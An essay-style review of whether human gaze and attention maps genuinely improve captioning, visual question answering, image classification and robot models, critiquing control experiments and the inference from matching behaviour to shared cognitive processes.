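The differences in vocabulary look more impressive. In the test captions, the version without gaze used 63 different words, the version with averaged gaze used 68, and the version with a separate recurrent network for sequential gaze used 109, while the speakers used 813. The system's counts come from one run of each version. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that gaze encourages more diverse and perhaps more targeted language by directing the network to specific parts of the image.

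However, the versions wrote different numbers of distinct captions. A version without speaker-specific gaze always receives the same input for a photograph and so writes the same caption, which gives 30 captions in all. The version with the additional recurrent network wrote an average of 4.4 different captions per photograph, or about 130. A set of 130 captions will probably contain a wider range of words than a set of 30. A fairer comparison would also have drawn four or five captions per photograph from the no-gaze version, which is easy to do by choosing at random among the words to which it assigns high probability.

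Takmaz and colleagues treat the 4.4 captions per photograph as a sign that the network uses differences between speakers' scanpaths. These differences do affect its captions, but different inputs usually produce different outputs, whether the scanpaths differ because speakers planned their descriptions differently, their eyes wandered or the eye tracker was slightly off.

They did test a more specific prediction, that if the network follows the link between gaze and speech, its captions should vary more for photographs where that link is strong. They divided the test photographs by whether speakers with similar scanpaths had given similar descriptions. For the 10 photographs where this correlation was significant, 35% of the captions were unique, compared with 27% for the other 20. The result fits the prediction, but it comes from one run and few photographs. The division is also unreliable,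 because many photographs had shown a significant correlation even when the speakers were shuffled. And a correlation is easier to detect when people's gaze varies a lot, so captions for the 10 photographs may have varied more only because the network's input did.

A better test would scramble the gaze data, either by training the network on one speaker's words with another speaker's eye movements or by swapping the recordings after training. If the captions did not become less like the speakers' descriptions, the network would be using gaze only as a source of variety. Takmaz and colleagues report no captioning model with scrambled gaze in the paper or its appendices, and the dissertation does not add one.

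Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since run a check of this kind in *VEGAS*, on a method that uses a viewer's gaze to choose among captions from current models. Gaze from the wrong video gave a worse match with the captions (p = 0.040), but an artificial pattern centred on the picture was not clearly worse than real gaze (p = 0.058).

### Doughnuts, buses and "uh"

Takmaz and colleagues also read the captions and found differences that the scores do not reflect. The no-gaze version's caption for one photograph described a woman standing in a kitchen, while the captions produced with averaged gaze and sequential gaze both mentioned doughnuts. This resembles Sugano and Bulling's result with kites, and neither result depends on the order of fixations.

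For a street scene with birds, the version with the additional recurrent network produced "uh uh uh uh met een aantal vogels" ("uh uh uh uh with some birds"). The version without gaze never produced "uh" in the test. Several speakers had hesitated over the same photograph, so the researchers suggest that gaze carries information about how uncertain a scene makes people. Gaze may indicate which photographs make people uncertain, but the version with averaged gaze also produced an "uh" here, and its input contains neither the timing of eye movements nor any individual speaker's gaze. Speakers typically say "uh" while working out what to say next, whereas the network performs the same amount of computation for every word and produces "uh" when the training descriptions make it a likely next word.

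In the most interesting example, a picture of buses, the no-gaze version wrote "a red bus and a bus", whereas the version with the additional recurrent network wrote "two buses that are parked". Takmaz and colleagues did not see this sort of compression in any other version, and conjecture that the additional network allows more abstract processing of what the speaker has looked at. They do not report how often it happened, and a larger network might have produced the same compression without gaze.

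Proff reports that the gaze system also repeats itself less, but the paper describes repetition as a weakness of all the versions. It gives "cars and cars" as an example from both the no-gaze version and the best sequential one. The abstract calls the sequential captions "more natural", but the researchers did not ask people to rate them.

### What such models could contribute to theories of speech

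Takmaz and colleagues argue that comparing ways of connecting gaze to language can help explain how the two work together in people. Each version of the model can serve as a hypothesis about speakers. If averaged gaze predicted descriptions as well as sequential gaze, the order in which speakers look at things would seem to matter little for what they say. If plain sequential gaze did best, words would seem to depend mainly on the latest fixations. If the version with an additional recurrent network did best, that would suggest speakers also draw on things they looked at several words earlier. The researchers propose using such models to study how gaze relates to filler words and repetitions, which few theories of captioning would otherwise have reason to consider.

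This is a reasonable way to use a model even if the network does not resemble a brain, but it requires reliable differences between the versions. One way to look for them would be to compare the probabilities each version assigns to the words people said. The 446 test descriptions contain about 5,500 words, and scoring every word would probably reveal more than comparing finished captions.

Even a reliable advantage for sequential gaze would be hard to interpret, because gaze is partly a result of planning. A speaker may look at the doughnuts because she has already decided to mention them. A network that receives this fixation just before producing "doughnuts" has part of her plan, so it can predict her words better without doing any comparable planning.

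Experiments on people have also found the reverse influence, of gaze on speech. Proff describes a 2007 study in which researchers manipulated where people first looked in pictures, such as one of a dog chasing a man. People who looked at the dog first tended to say that a dog was chasing a man, and those who looked at the man first were more likely to say that he was being chased or running away. Researchers could test the captioning network in the same way, by keeping the photograph, changing which figure the first gaze map shows, and seeing whether the sentence changes as people's did. Takmaz and colleagues did not try this. A positive result would show that the network had learned how first looks affect sentences, a more specific finding than that its captions vary.

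By 2024, captioning had moved to much larger networks trained on far more data, and Takmaz expected that fine-tuning them on small collections of human signals might bring only modest gains. The dissertation still proposes extending the gaze models to predict the speaker's next gaze along with the next word. Gaze would then be a training target, and the system would no longer need an eye tracker for each new photograph. It would have to produce its own scanpath instead of following one a speaker had already planned.

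## Whether the human content of the data causes the improvement

When training on human data improves a model, the human content of the data may not be the cause. An extra term in the loss can help by itself, by stopping the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Researchers can test for this by retraining the model with noise of the same form in place of the human data. If the improvement remains, it did not depend on the human content. Takmaz and colleagues did not run this test on their gaze-guided captioner, but others have run it on question-answering models, image classifiers and robots.

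### Shuffled, random and inverted controls

Several replacements are possible, and each removes something different from the human maps:

| Replacement | What it keeps | What follows if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled maps: each image gets the map of another image | General habits, such as looking at the middle | The gain does not depend on what people looked at in each image |
| Inverted maps: high values become low, and low values high | The regions people picked out, with the opposite meaning | The model does not need to be steered towards the relevant regions |
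| Random maps | Only the format | The gain does not require human data |
| Computed maps, from a formula or another model | Whatever useful locations the computation finds | The gain does not require recordings of these particular people |

The same logic applies to reading times, where researchers can give each word a random time.

Comparing human maps with random maps can mislead if researchers don't also test the model without maps. Suppose a model scores 50% without maps, 50% with human maps and 45% with random maps. It scores five points higher with human maps than with random ones, but only because the random maps lower its score.

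### Question answering with the wrong maps

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture, such as "Is this food sweet?" It can often guess the answer from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. In the VQA-CP v2 dataset, such guesses are often wrong because the answer frequencies change between training and test. For yes/no questions, the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

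HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019, were meant to make models rely on the relevant part of the picture instead. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to each region i:

Sᵢ = Σₖ ∂P / ∂vᵢₖ

P is the probability the model gives to the answer, and vᵢₖ is the k-th number in the model's summary of region i. A high Sᵢ means slightly increasing those numbers would make the answer much more probable.

HINT uses maps that people made by sharpening parts of a blurred picture with a mouse. It penalises the model when the order of its sensitivity to two regions differs from their order in the human map. SCR only requires the important regions to be identified. It penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

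Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested both methods with human data and with controls. They trained HINT on the mouse-made maps, which exist for 9% of the questions, and SCR on regions taken from people's written explanations of the answers. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The last column is for separate models trained and tested on VQA v2, an ordinary dataset without the change in answer frequencies.

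| Method and maps | Shifted test | Its training questions | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human | 49.1% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted | 49.2% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random | 49.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |

On the shifted test, random maps worked as well as the human data, even when the researchers drew new random maps on every pass through the training data. The model therefore did not need to rely on the same regions each time.

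Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. The untouched model answers 84.0% of the training questions correctly, partly by learning that "no" is usually right. The additional loss weakens this tendency, which lowers accuracy on the training questions but raises it on a test where "yes" is more common. The results by question type fit this account. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to 67.2% with inverted maps. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, HINT with human maps scored 47.5%, against 47.2% for the untouched model.

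If this explanation is right, a penalty that uses no human data should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried the loss

loss = error against the correct answers + error against all zeros

The second term grows whenever the model gives any answer a high score, including the correct one. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions brought accuracy on the shifted test to 48.9%. Like HINT and SCR, it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, here to 62.6%.

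The shifted test was meant to show whether models used the picture, but methods could raise their scores just by reducing the models' tendency to guess. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) calls this kind of testing an example of Goodhart's law in its subtitle. Its own experiments follow a common practice that it describes as flawed. They report each model at the point in training where it scored best on the shifted test, so the same questions are used to select the model and to evaluate it.

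### What the human maps changed

The human maps did have some effect. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the most influence on each correct answer was among the three most relevant regions. This was true for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's, but both figures were higher than with inverted or random maps.

The human maps also affected which questions the models got right. Any two of the HINT models trained on inverted or random maps were both right or both wrong on 94–97% of the test questions. When one of them was compared with the model trained on human maps, the figure was only 90–92%. With SCR, accuracy on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number was 48.0% with human data and 45.1% with random maps. Random maps did better on yes/no questions, so the overall scores were equal.

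The equal scores don't prove that human maps are useless for answering questions, because HINT and SCR passed on very little of the maps' content. With human maps, HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps from 0.01 to only 0.10, and random maps raised it to between 0.05 and 0.06. SCR produced a correlation of 0.03 with the correct regions and 0.06 with the inverted ones. Since both methods hardly changed which regions the model used, the results can't show what would happen if it used the right ones.

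### Methods that need the right regions

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that does fail with random maps. Like HINT, it trains the model's sensitivities to match the supplied map. It also trains the model to answer correctly when the unimportant regions are blanked out, and to give low-confidence answers when the important regions are blanked out. Finally, it penalises sensitivity to unimportant regions.

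They tested VisFIS on three datasets with shifted answer frequencies, and compared it with a model that learned from pictures with randomly chosen regions blanked out:

| Dataset | No maps | Random blanking | VisFIS | VisFIS, random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

With random maps, VisFIS did worse than a model without maps on all three datasets, probably because it often blanked out the region that contained the answer. Comparing correct maps with random ones therefore exaggerates the benefit of correct maps. Random blanking is the better comparison, and VisFIS with correct maps still scores higher by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT.

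Ying and colleagues attribute the gains to human supervision, but only the VQA-HAT maps came from people marking what they needed to see. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes, so the program that drew them also supplies the relevant regions. For GQA, the researchers worked out the regions from each question and a list of the objects in the picture. The results are good evidence that showing a model which regions matter can improve it, but weaker evidence that people's own maps help, because VQA-HAT is the smallest dataset and showed the smallest gain.

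The best accuracy also didn't require a closer match to the maps. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the supplied maps was 0.29 when the model was trained without maps and 0.23 when it was trained with VisFIS, the most accurate method. Training only for agreement with the maps raised the correlation to 0.37 and accuracy to 41.6%. Some of the benefit of VisFIS must therefore come from practice with incomplete pictures, which doesn't require the importance scores to resemble a map.

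An importance score can also misrepresent what the model relies on. Ying and colleagues checked this by removing regions to see whether the model's confidence changed as the scores predicted. When the scores passed this test, the model was right about 90% of the time where the scores agreed most with the supplied map, and about 12.5% of the time where they agreed least. When the scores failed, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.

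In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the shifted tests are flawed because models can pass them without using the relevant image regions. On a large shifted version of GQA, a standard model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but by their measure, two thirds of those correct answers did not depend on the relevant regions.

Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by altering the description of the picture given to the model. If the right answer to a question was "cat", they might replace the cat with a dog and keep the question, so that a model guessing from the question would be wrong. The same type of model scored 40.1% on the original test and 16.3% on the altered one. They then trained it on descriptions they had corrected so that the objects relevant to each question were always present and accurate. Its score on the altered test rose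 to 64.4%, while its score on the original hardly changed. Part of this rise may have come from the altered test descriptions also being accurate, which made them more like the new training data.

Inaccurate descriptions of image regions may also have held back the earlier methods. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), the same two researchers point out that a map can direct a model to the right region when the model's summary of that region lacks the relevant information. They report that directing models to relevant regions can be much more effective once this problem is corrected.

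### An image classifier that absorbed human data

Knights ran a shuffled control on the image classifier whose attention became more like people's without its accuracy improving. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The training maps came from people who explored 10,000 photographs with a mouse. Fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the network's parameters.

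For the control, Knights repeated the training but paired each photograph with the map of a different one. The model trained on the correct maps matched human attention better than this control on all five measures. Its closer match therefore depended on where people had looked in each photograph.

Knights also compared how strongly people and the models favoured certain objects. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention per unit of area. The last row gives the spread of attention over the image in bits, where lower values mean more concentrated attention.

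| Measure | People | Correct maps | Shuffled maps | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Preference for small objects over large | 0.030 | 0.009 | −0.0004 | −0.007 |
| Spread of attention | 14.99 | 15.38 | 15.41 | 15.42 |

Training with the correct maps closed about a seventh of the gap between the untouched model and humans in the preference for people and animals. Training with shuffled maps produced half of that change. The shuffled maps keep the human tendency to look at the middle of an image, where photographers often place people and animals, which could explain their effect. For object size, the correct maps closed 43% of the gap and the shuffled maps closed 18%.

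Attention to people and animals was 0.36 in the model with correct maps and 0.34 in the model with shuffled ones. Attention to inanimate objects was also higher with correct maps, at 0.33 compared with 0.31. Most of the difference between the models thus reflects more attention to labelled objects of every kind, and the preference for people and animals differs by only 0.004. Knights concludes that the correct maps specifically strengthened this preference, but bases this on a test of attention to people and animals. Knights does not report a separate test of the difference in preference.

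Classification accuracy was unchanged on ordinary photographs and also held on photographs with distortions such as snow and blur, and on a collection of objects in unusual positions. The design made both gains and losses unlikely, because Knights penalised changes to the classifier's final summary of the image, froze the layer that names the object, and trained without object labels. The result shows that a model can learn some human attention patterns without losing accuracy, but it is a poor test of whether those patterns could improve it.

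Knights then tried an equivalent procedure on ResNet-50, an older network without separate attention layers. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that attention is easier to adjust safely when it has its own parameters. However, the training also used a different kind of attention map, a smaller λ and a lower learning rate, so the type of network may not be the cause. Because the loss rewarded a closer match to the human maps, the large drop in correlation suggests that the training itself went wrong. Knights did not run a shuffled control for this network.

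HINT and SCR improved the task score without needing human content. Knights's transformer did take in human content, but its task score didn't improve. Anyone who claims that human content improved a model's performance therefore needs evidence that the task score rose and that the gain disappears when the human content is removed.

### First-person video

*Gaze-VLM* reports large task gains, but its controls leave it uncertain whether the human content of the data caused them. The researchers used about 33 hours of first-person video from 80 people, with recordings of where the camera wearers looked. They trained models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds, using the gaze recordings as a training target. Another AI model, GPT-4V, wrote most of the detail in the reference descriptions, and the score measures how close the trained models' descriptions are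 to these in meaning.

Across five models, gaze training raised the score for predicting future activity by 0.09 to 0.10, and the score for describing current activity by 0.05 to 0.07. The researchers looked at several alternative explanations with one of the models, OpenFlamingo. The scores for future activity were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.653 |
| Two extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.670 |
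| Gaze drawn on the images | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates given as text | 0.702 |
| Attention matched to a single gaze point | 0.651 |
| Attention matched to gaze over 200 milliseconds | 0.751 |

The extra layers account for less than a fifth of the gain, so the gaze loss clearly contributed. But it didn't help when the target was a single gaze point, even though that point came from the right person at the right moment. Combining the points from a fifth of a second produced the entire improvement. A fixation often lasts at least that long, so the combined map will often mark much the same place as the single point. The researchers suggest that single points are noisy because some fall in the middle of an eye movement. Another possibility is that the target's shape matters more than its exact location.

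Shuffled gaze would help separate these explanations, since it would keep the shape of the combined maps but put them in the wrong places. The researchers did not try shuffled or random gaze, but they used gaze from a prediction model on a standard test that lacked gaze recordings. A score for predicting which object the wearer would use next rose from 22.1 to 25.0. The model can thus benefit without recordings of the wearer's gaze, although the prediction model had learned from other people's gaze.

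### Robots

In *GazeAct*, Pani and colleagues ran some of the missing controls on their household and hospital robot. They kept the gaze loss and changed where its target maps came from. Average success over six tasks was:

| Target for the robot's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Middle of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another model | 67.2% |
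| Operator's recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The uninformative targets lowered the robot's performance, unlike the random maps in the question-answering study, so a general regularising effect of the loss can't explain the robot's improvement. Predicted gaze provided 7.7 of the 14 points gained. The operator's recorded gaze added the other 6.3 and did best on every task. With 100 trials per task, that 6.3-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

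The prediction model had learned from human gaze, so this comparison measures the value of recording the operator rather than of human gaze in general. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* had already reported success rates 8–10% higher with synthetic gaze. The comparison may also understate the value of the operator's gaze, because the operator watched one camera at a time and the researchers had to work out the matching point in the other views. When they could not, which happened for more than a fifth of the wrist-camera views, they used the middle of the image, a target that did harm when used alone.

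Pani and colleagues did not shuffle each operator's gaze across moments or demonstrations, which would be a stricter control because it would preserve the size and typical position of the gaze maps. Their results make it likely that the location of the target matters, but do not show how much of the benefit depends on the operator looking at the right thing at the right moment.

Zhou and colleagues ran further controls on the crosshair in their ball-catching task, training a separate robot policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) for each kind of cue. The robot did no better with a crosshair in a random place (10%) or on the ball's current position (12%) than with none (14%), so neither a visible mark nor information about where the ball was sufficed. Only the two forward-looking cues, the computed future position (38%) and predicted gaze (52%), helped.

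The robot evidently needed information about the future. Whether gaze supplies it better than the formula is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained each policy only once. They also ran these controls on only one of their six tasks. On the other five, the large average gain from gaze prompts shows that the cue helps, but the researchers did not compare it with a random or computed crosshair. For the version that used gaze as a training target, they did not run a random-gaze control on any task.

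The timing of the operators' eye movements suggests that their gaze contained information the formula lacked. After their eyes settled near the catching point, their arms began to move an average of 0.95 seconds later, and the ball arrived about half a second after that. When Zhou and colleagues applied the formula at the moment the eyes settled, it missed the arrival point by an average of 420 pixels in an image 2,160 pixels wide, compared with 118 pixels at the start of the arm movement. But the operators chose where to catch the ball, so their gaze reflected a plan as well as a forecast. A robot given this cue may do better because someone has already chosen a good place to catch the ball.

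## Why matching behaviour does not establish a shared process

Controls such as shuffled gaze can show that a model improved because of the human content of its training data. They can't show that the model now works as people do. The usual argument for that further claim goes from behaviour to process:

1. People produce a signal S, such as scanpaths, by some process P.
2. The model also produces S.
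3. Therefore the model also has process P.

The argument is invalid as it stands. It needs the extra premise that only P yields S.

A model that uses the same process as people should produce data like theirs, but matching data do not establish a shared process, because a different process could produce the same data. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this mistaken inference in research that compares networks with brains and behaviour. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the right time, but nobody could learn how the gears work by opening the digital one.

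They also point out that researchers apply a double standard, counting matches as evidence for a shared process but rarely counting failures as evidence against it. For example, imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda may cause a network to label it a gibbon. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, and seldom that it never worked like human vision.

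Scientists seldom claim that a match proves a similar process, and many write only that it "suggests" one. Guest and Martin accept that such wording makes the argument probabilistic. Its strength then depends on how many other processes could have produced the same signal.

### A lookup table of scanpaths

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers are always sensible, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

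The equivalent for eye movements is easy to build. The MIT1003 collection contains the scanpaths of 15 viewers for each of 1,003 photographs. A program could store them and, given one of the photographs, return one of that photograph's 15 scanpaths at random. Its output would look perfectly human because people produced every scanpath. But the program does not recognise objects, compare regions or choose where to look next, so the premise that only P yields S is false.

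One objection is that the table fails on any photograph it does not contain, whereas researchers test real models on new photographs. Block considered a similar objection. By a rough estimate, his machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

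That reply is less useful against claims about existing models. Even for black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, a complete lookup table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. A network that predicts gaze well on new photographs therefore can't be using such a table. But this rules out only one alternative to the human process. The centre-bias model, which doesn't receive the image, also works on new photographs.

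Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion about intelligence. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that a body controlled by a huge set of spreadsheets instead of a brain would have the same thoughts as a person if its inputs and outputs were the same. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. These disputes are about what it takes to have a mind. Even if Pelczar is right, looking up a row in a spreadsheet is a different process from the one in a brain.

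### What "the same process" could mean

A claim that two systems share a process has to specify a level of description, and the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

When a person looks at a photograph, the problem might be to find out what is happening in the scene with sharp vision in only a small area. The steps might be to give each region a priority, move the eyes to the region with the highest priority, and then lower the priority of places already visited. Neurons and eye muscles carry out these steps. Computer programs don't have these neurons, and many different programs could be solving the same problem, so a claim that a model "thinks like a person" is usually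 about the steps, which belong to the algorithmic level. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can match people at the computational level while using different representations and steps.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains it with a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One program that does this calculates

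(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and another calculates

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n).

The programs are weakly equivalent because they give the same output for every input. To be strongly equivalent, their intermediate states would also have to correspond one to one and occur in the same order. They don't, because the second program doubles n and then subtracts n. No list of inputs and outputs could show which program the computer is running.

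Buller concludes that any evidence has to concern the states between input and output. An experiment by Saul Sternberg shows how psychologists can obtain it. In 1966 he showed people a list of one to six digits, then showed them one digit and asked whether it had been in the list. People took longer when the list was longer, which suggested that they were checking the digits in memory. A search that stopped at the matching digit would finish sooner when that digit came early in the list. Sternberg found that the digit's position made no difference, and inferred that people check the whole list even after finding a match. Both kinds of search give the same answers, but they would produce different response times.

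Whether two systems share a process also depends on what counts as a single step. One program may multiply two numbers in one operation, while another adds repeatedly. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* calls the basic operations from which a system builds its procedures its "functional architecture", and notes that researchers need evidence that an operation is basic. A neural network's basic operations are additions and multiplications, while a psychologist's account of looking at a picture might use shifts of attention and comparisons with memory. Claiming strong equivalence between the two makes sense only after someone has shown which groups of the network's operations correspond to those mental steps.

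### How much a match should change the odds

Since a match can't prove a shared process, it is more useful to ask how much more likely it makes one. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a match with a shared process / chance of a match with a different process)

Suppose a researcher gives a shared process odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the model was trained to match S, it will probably match S whatever process it uses. If the probability of a match is 90% with or without a shared process, a match leaves the odds at 1 to 4. Now suppose the model never trained on S, and would match it 90% of the time with a shared process but only 30% of the time with a rival one. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

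The same numbers show what a failure would mean. A model with the human process would fail the second test 10% of the time, and one with a rival process 70% of the time, so a failure divides the odds by seven:

| Result | Chance if the process is shared | Chance if it is different | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on a signal used in training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 4 |
| Match on a signal not used in training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 4 |
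| Failure on a signal not used in training | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 to 28 |

The probabilities are invented, and real cases are less clear-cut. A model trained on gaze may be tested on a new kind of picture for which different processes would produce different gaze, and the ratio would then be above 1. But the preference for small objects that Knights's image classifier learned from its training maps belongs close to the first row.

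Wen and colleagues matched human eye-movement data without fitting any part of their method, AUTO-SUM, to eye movements. AUTO-SUM removes the objects from a photograph one at a time. A language model describes the original and each edited version, and the object whose removal changes the description most gets the highest score. Wen and colleagues tested the method on 36 images that 45 people had described and 40 images that 6,720 people had viewed freely. In both sets, people looked at the highest-scoring objects for about as long as at those chosen by DeepGaze IIE, a model trained on human fixations.

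AUTO-SUM also came closer than existing models to matching how people respond to changes in meaning. For pairs of look-alike images on which those models predicted much the same gaze, the median correlation between its maps for the two images was 0.50 or 0.55, depending on the version, compared with 0.25 for human gaze. These results support the computational-level claim that people look at whatever matters most to the meaning of a scene, but not the claim that people and AUTO-SUM share an algorithm, since nobody thinks people choose where to look by deleting objects one at a time and comparing written descriptions.

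### Many signals and hard tasks

Defenders of the inference can reply that many matches together are strong evidence, even if a single match is weak. A different process might produce human-like gaze by luck, but it is less likely to produce human-like response times and errors too. If the odds of a shared process start at 1 to 4 and each match triples them, two matches raise them to 9 to 4 and three raise them to 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. Shah and colleagues agree that matching a broad range of human behaviour strengthens the case, and cite Centaur, a language model trained on choices from 160 psychology experiments.

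This reply works only if the signals are independent and the model did not train on them. Suppose a rival process that passes the first test has a 0.9 chance of passing the second, the same chance as the human process. The second match then adds nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 4. Gaze maps for two sets of holiday photographs would be a poor pair of tests, because a habit of looking at faces in the middle would help a model match both. If researchers train a model on all the signals, even a hundred matches may add little. Training on one signal and testing on another can provide more evidence. Some researchers do this by training an image-recognition network on what people see as important, then comparing the network with brain recordings.

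Orr and colleagues objected to Centaur on the grounds that a large network could fit almost any pattern. This objection is old, and it applies here too. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who wrote in 1988 that a single network could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes.

Researchers who train networks on tasks, with no human signal as a target, have another reply. Recognising objects under changing light and from different angles is hard, and there may be few good ways to do it, so evolution and training could arrive at similar solutions. This idea is more plausible given the networks that came to agree with people about object similarity after learning only to sort pictures into a few broad classes.

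In terms of Bayes' rule, this argument mainly supports higher starting odds. If only a few processes can do the job, a researcher might begin at 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 4. A match on a signal used in training would still not change those odds. Tasks can also force different systems to produce similar outputs without forcing similar steps, as the two clocks illustrate. Finally, the reply depends on the model and the person having the same task and limits, which is often not the case for models that predict gaze.

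### The demand for controlled experiments

In a 2022 article, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the usual tests of neural networks as models of human vision. These tests measure how well a network predicts people's errors or brain activity over a large collection of images, but researchers cannot tell from a good score which features of the images produced it. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models on controlled psychology experiments, which change one factor at a time to test a particular hypothesis.

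A person who recognises animals by shape and a network that recognises them by texture will both correctly identify an elephant in an ordinary photograph, because its shape and skin are both visible. More photographs like this would add to the agreement without revealing the difference in method. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin could reveal it, because the person would answer "cat" and the network would answer "elephant".

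In a 2023 study, Bowers and Valerio Biscione tested whether networks group parts of an image as people do, for example by treating nearby dots as belonging together. The results were mixed, according to Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Like Attention?*. Some networks were sensitive to how close together parts were or whether they formed a line, but perhaps mainly at the late stages where the network reaches its decision. In people, grouping is thought to organise the scene earlier, before they select and recognise objects. Networks and people could therefore show similar sensitivities through different sequences of steps.

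Shah and colleagues make much the same demand of language models and models that combine text with images. They point out that a model can fit the data well on average and still fail in the one comparison the experiment was designed to make. They also recommend removing or altering parts of a model to find out which ones the match depends on. Such experiments let researchers examine the states between input and output more directly than psychologists can in people. The written reasoning that many current models produce before an answer is a less reliable guide, because the answer may be fixed before the reasoning begins.

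### Scanpaths as strings of digits

In *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026) trained a general image-and-text model with about 8 billion parameters to predict scanpaths. They divided each photograph into a 100 by 100 grid and wrote each fixation as two numbers from 00 to 99, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical. The model learned to continue a list such as "(50, 48), (21, 48)" one digit at a time, the same way it would continue a sentence.

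Agrawal and colleagues measure success in bits of information gained over the centre bias. On MIT1003 the model scored 2.18 bits per fixation, so it typically gave the viewer's next fixation about 4.5 times the probability that the centre bias gave it. DeepGaze III, an earlier specialised design, scored 1.49 bits, or about 2.8 times, even though they had given it a larger image encoder.

The model is therefore a very good predictor of where people look. But it has almost none of the limits that make people move their eyes:

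| People | DeepGaze3.5-VL |
|---|---|
| See sharply only near the current fixation | Receives the whole image before the first fixation |
| Gain new detail from each fixation | Gains only two more numbers in a list |
| Have to move their eyes with muscles, which takes time | Writes digits, with no built-in cost for distance |
| Decide when they have seen enough | Receives the number of fixations in its instructions |
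| May forget where they have looked | Has every earlier position available in the list |

The second row is the most important. A person looks at a sign to read it, and the text may determine where they look next. DeepGaze3.5-VL gains no new information about the sign by writing down its position. It also fixes the first digit of the horizontal position before any other part of the location, a step that no theory of eye movements proposes.

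The model has evidently learned that where people look next depends on where they have already looked. When Agrawal and colleagues shuffled the order of fixations in human scanpaths, the later ones became harder for the model to predict. They also trained a version that could not learn from the order, and its score fell from about 2.7 bits early in the scanpath to about 0.25 by the twelfth fixation, while the full model's score stayed fairly steady. People might avoid returning to a place because their visual system temporarily suppresses it, or because they remember what was there. In either case, a network could learn the resulting pattern from the recordings.

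Agrawal and colleagues also trained a version of their model on how long each fixation lasted. They then changed only the recorded length of one fixation in one photograph. As they raised it from 50 to 600 milliseconds, the model's prediction for the next fixation became more spread out, and its uncertainty rose from 9.56 to 10.68 bits. They link this to known differences between short and long fixations, and say the model recovered these differences purely from data.

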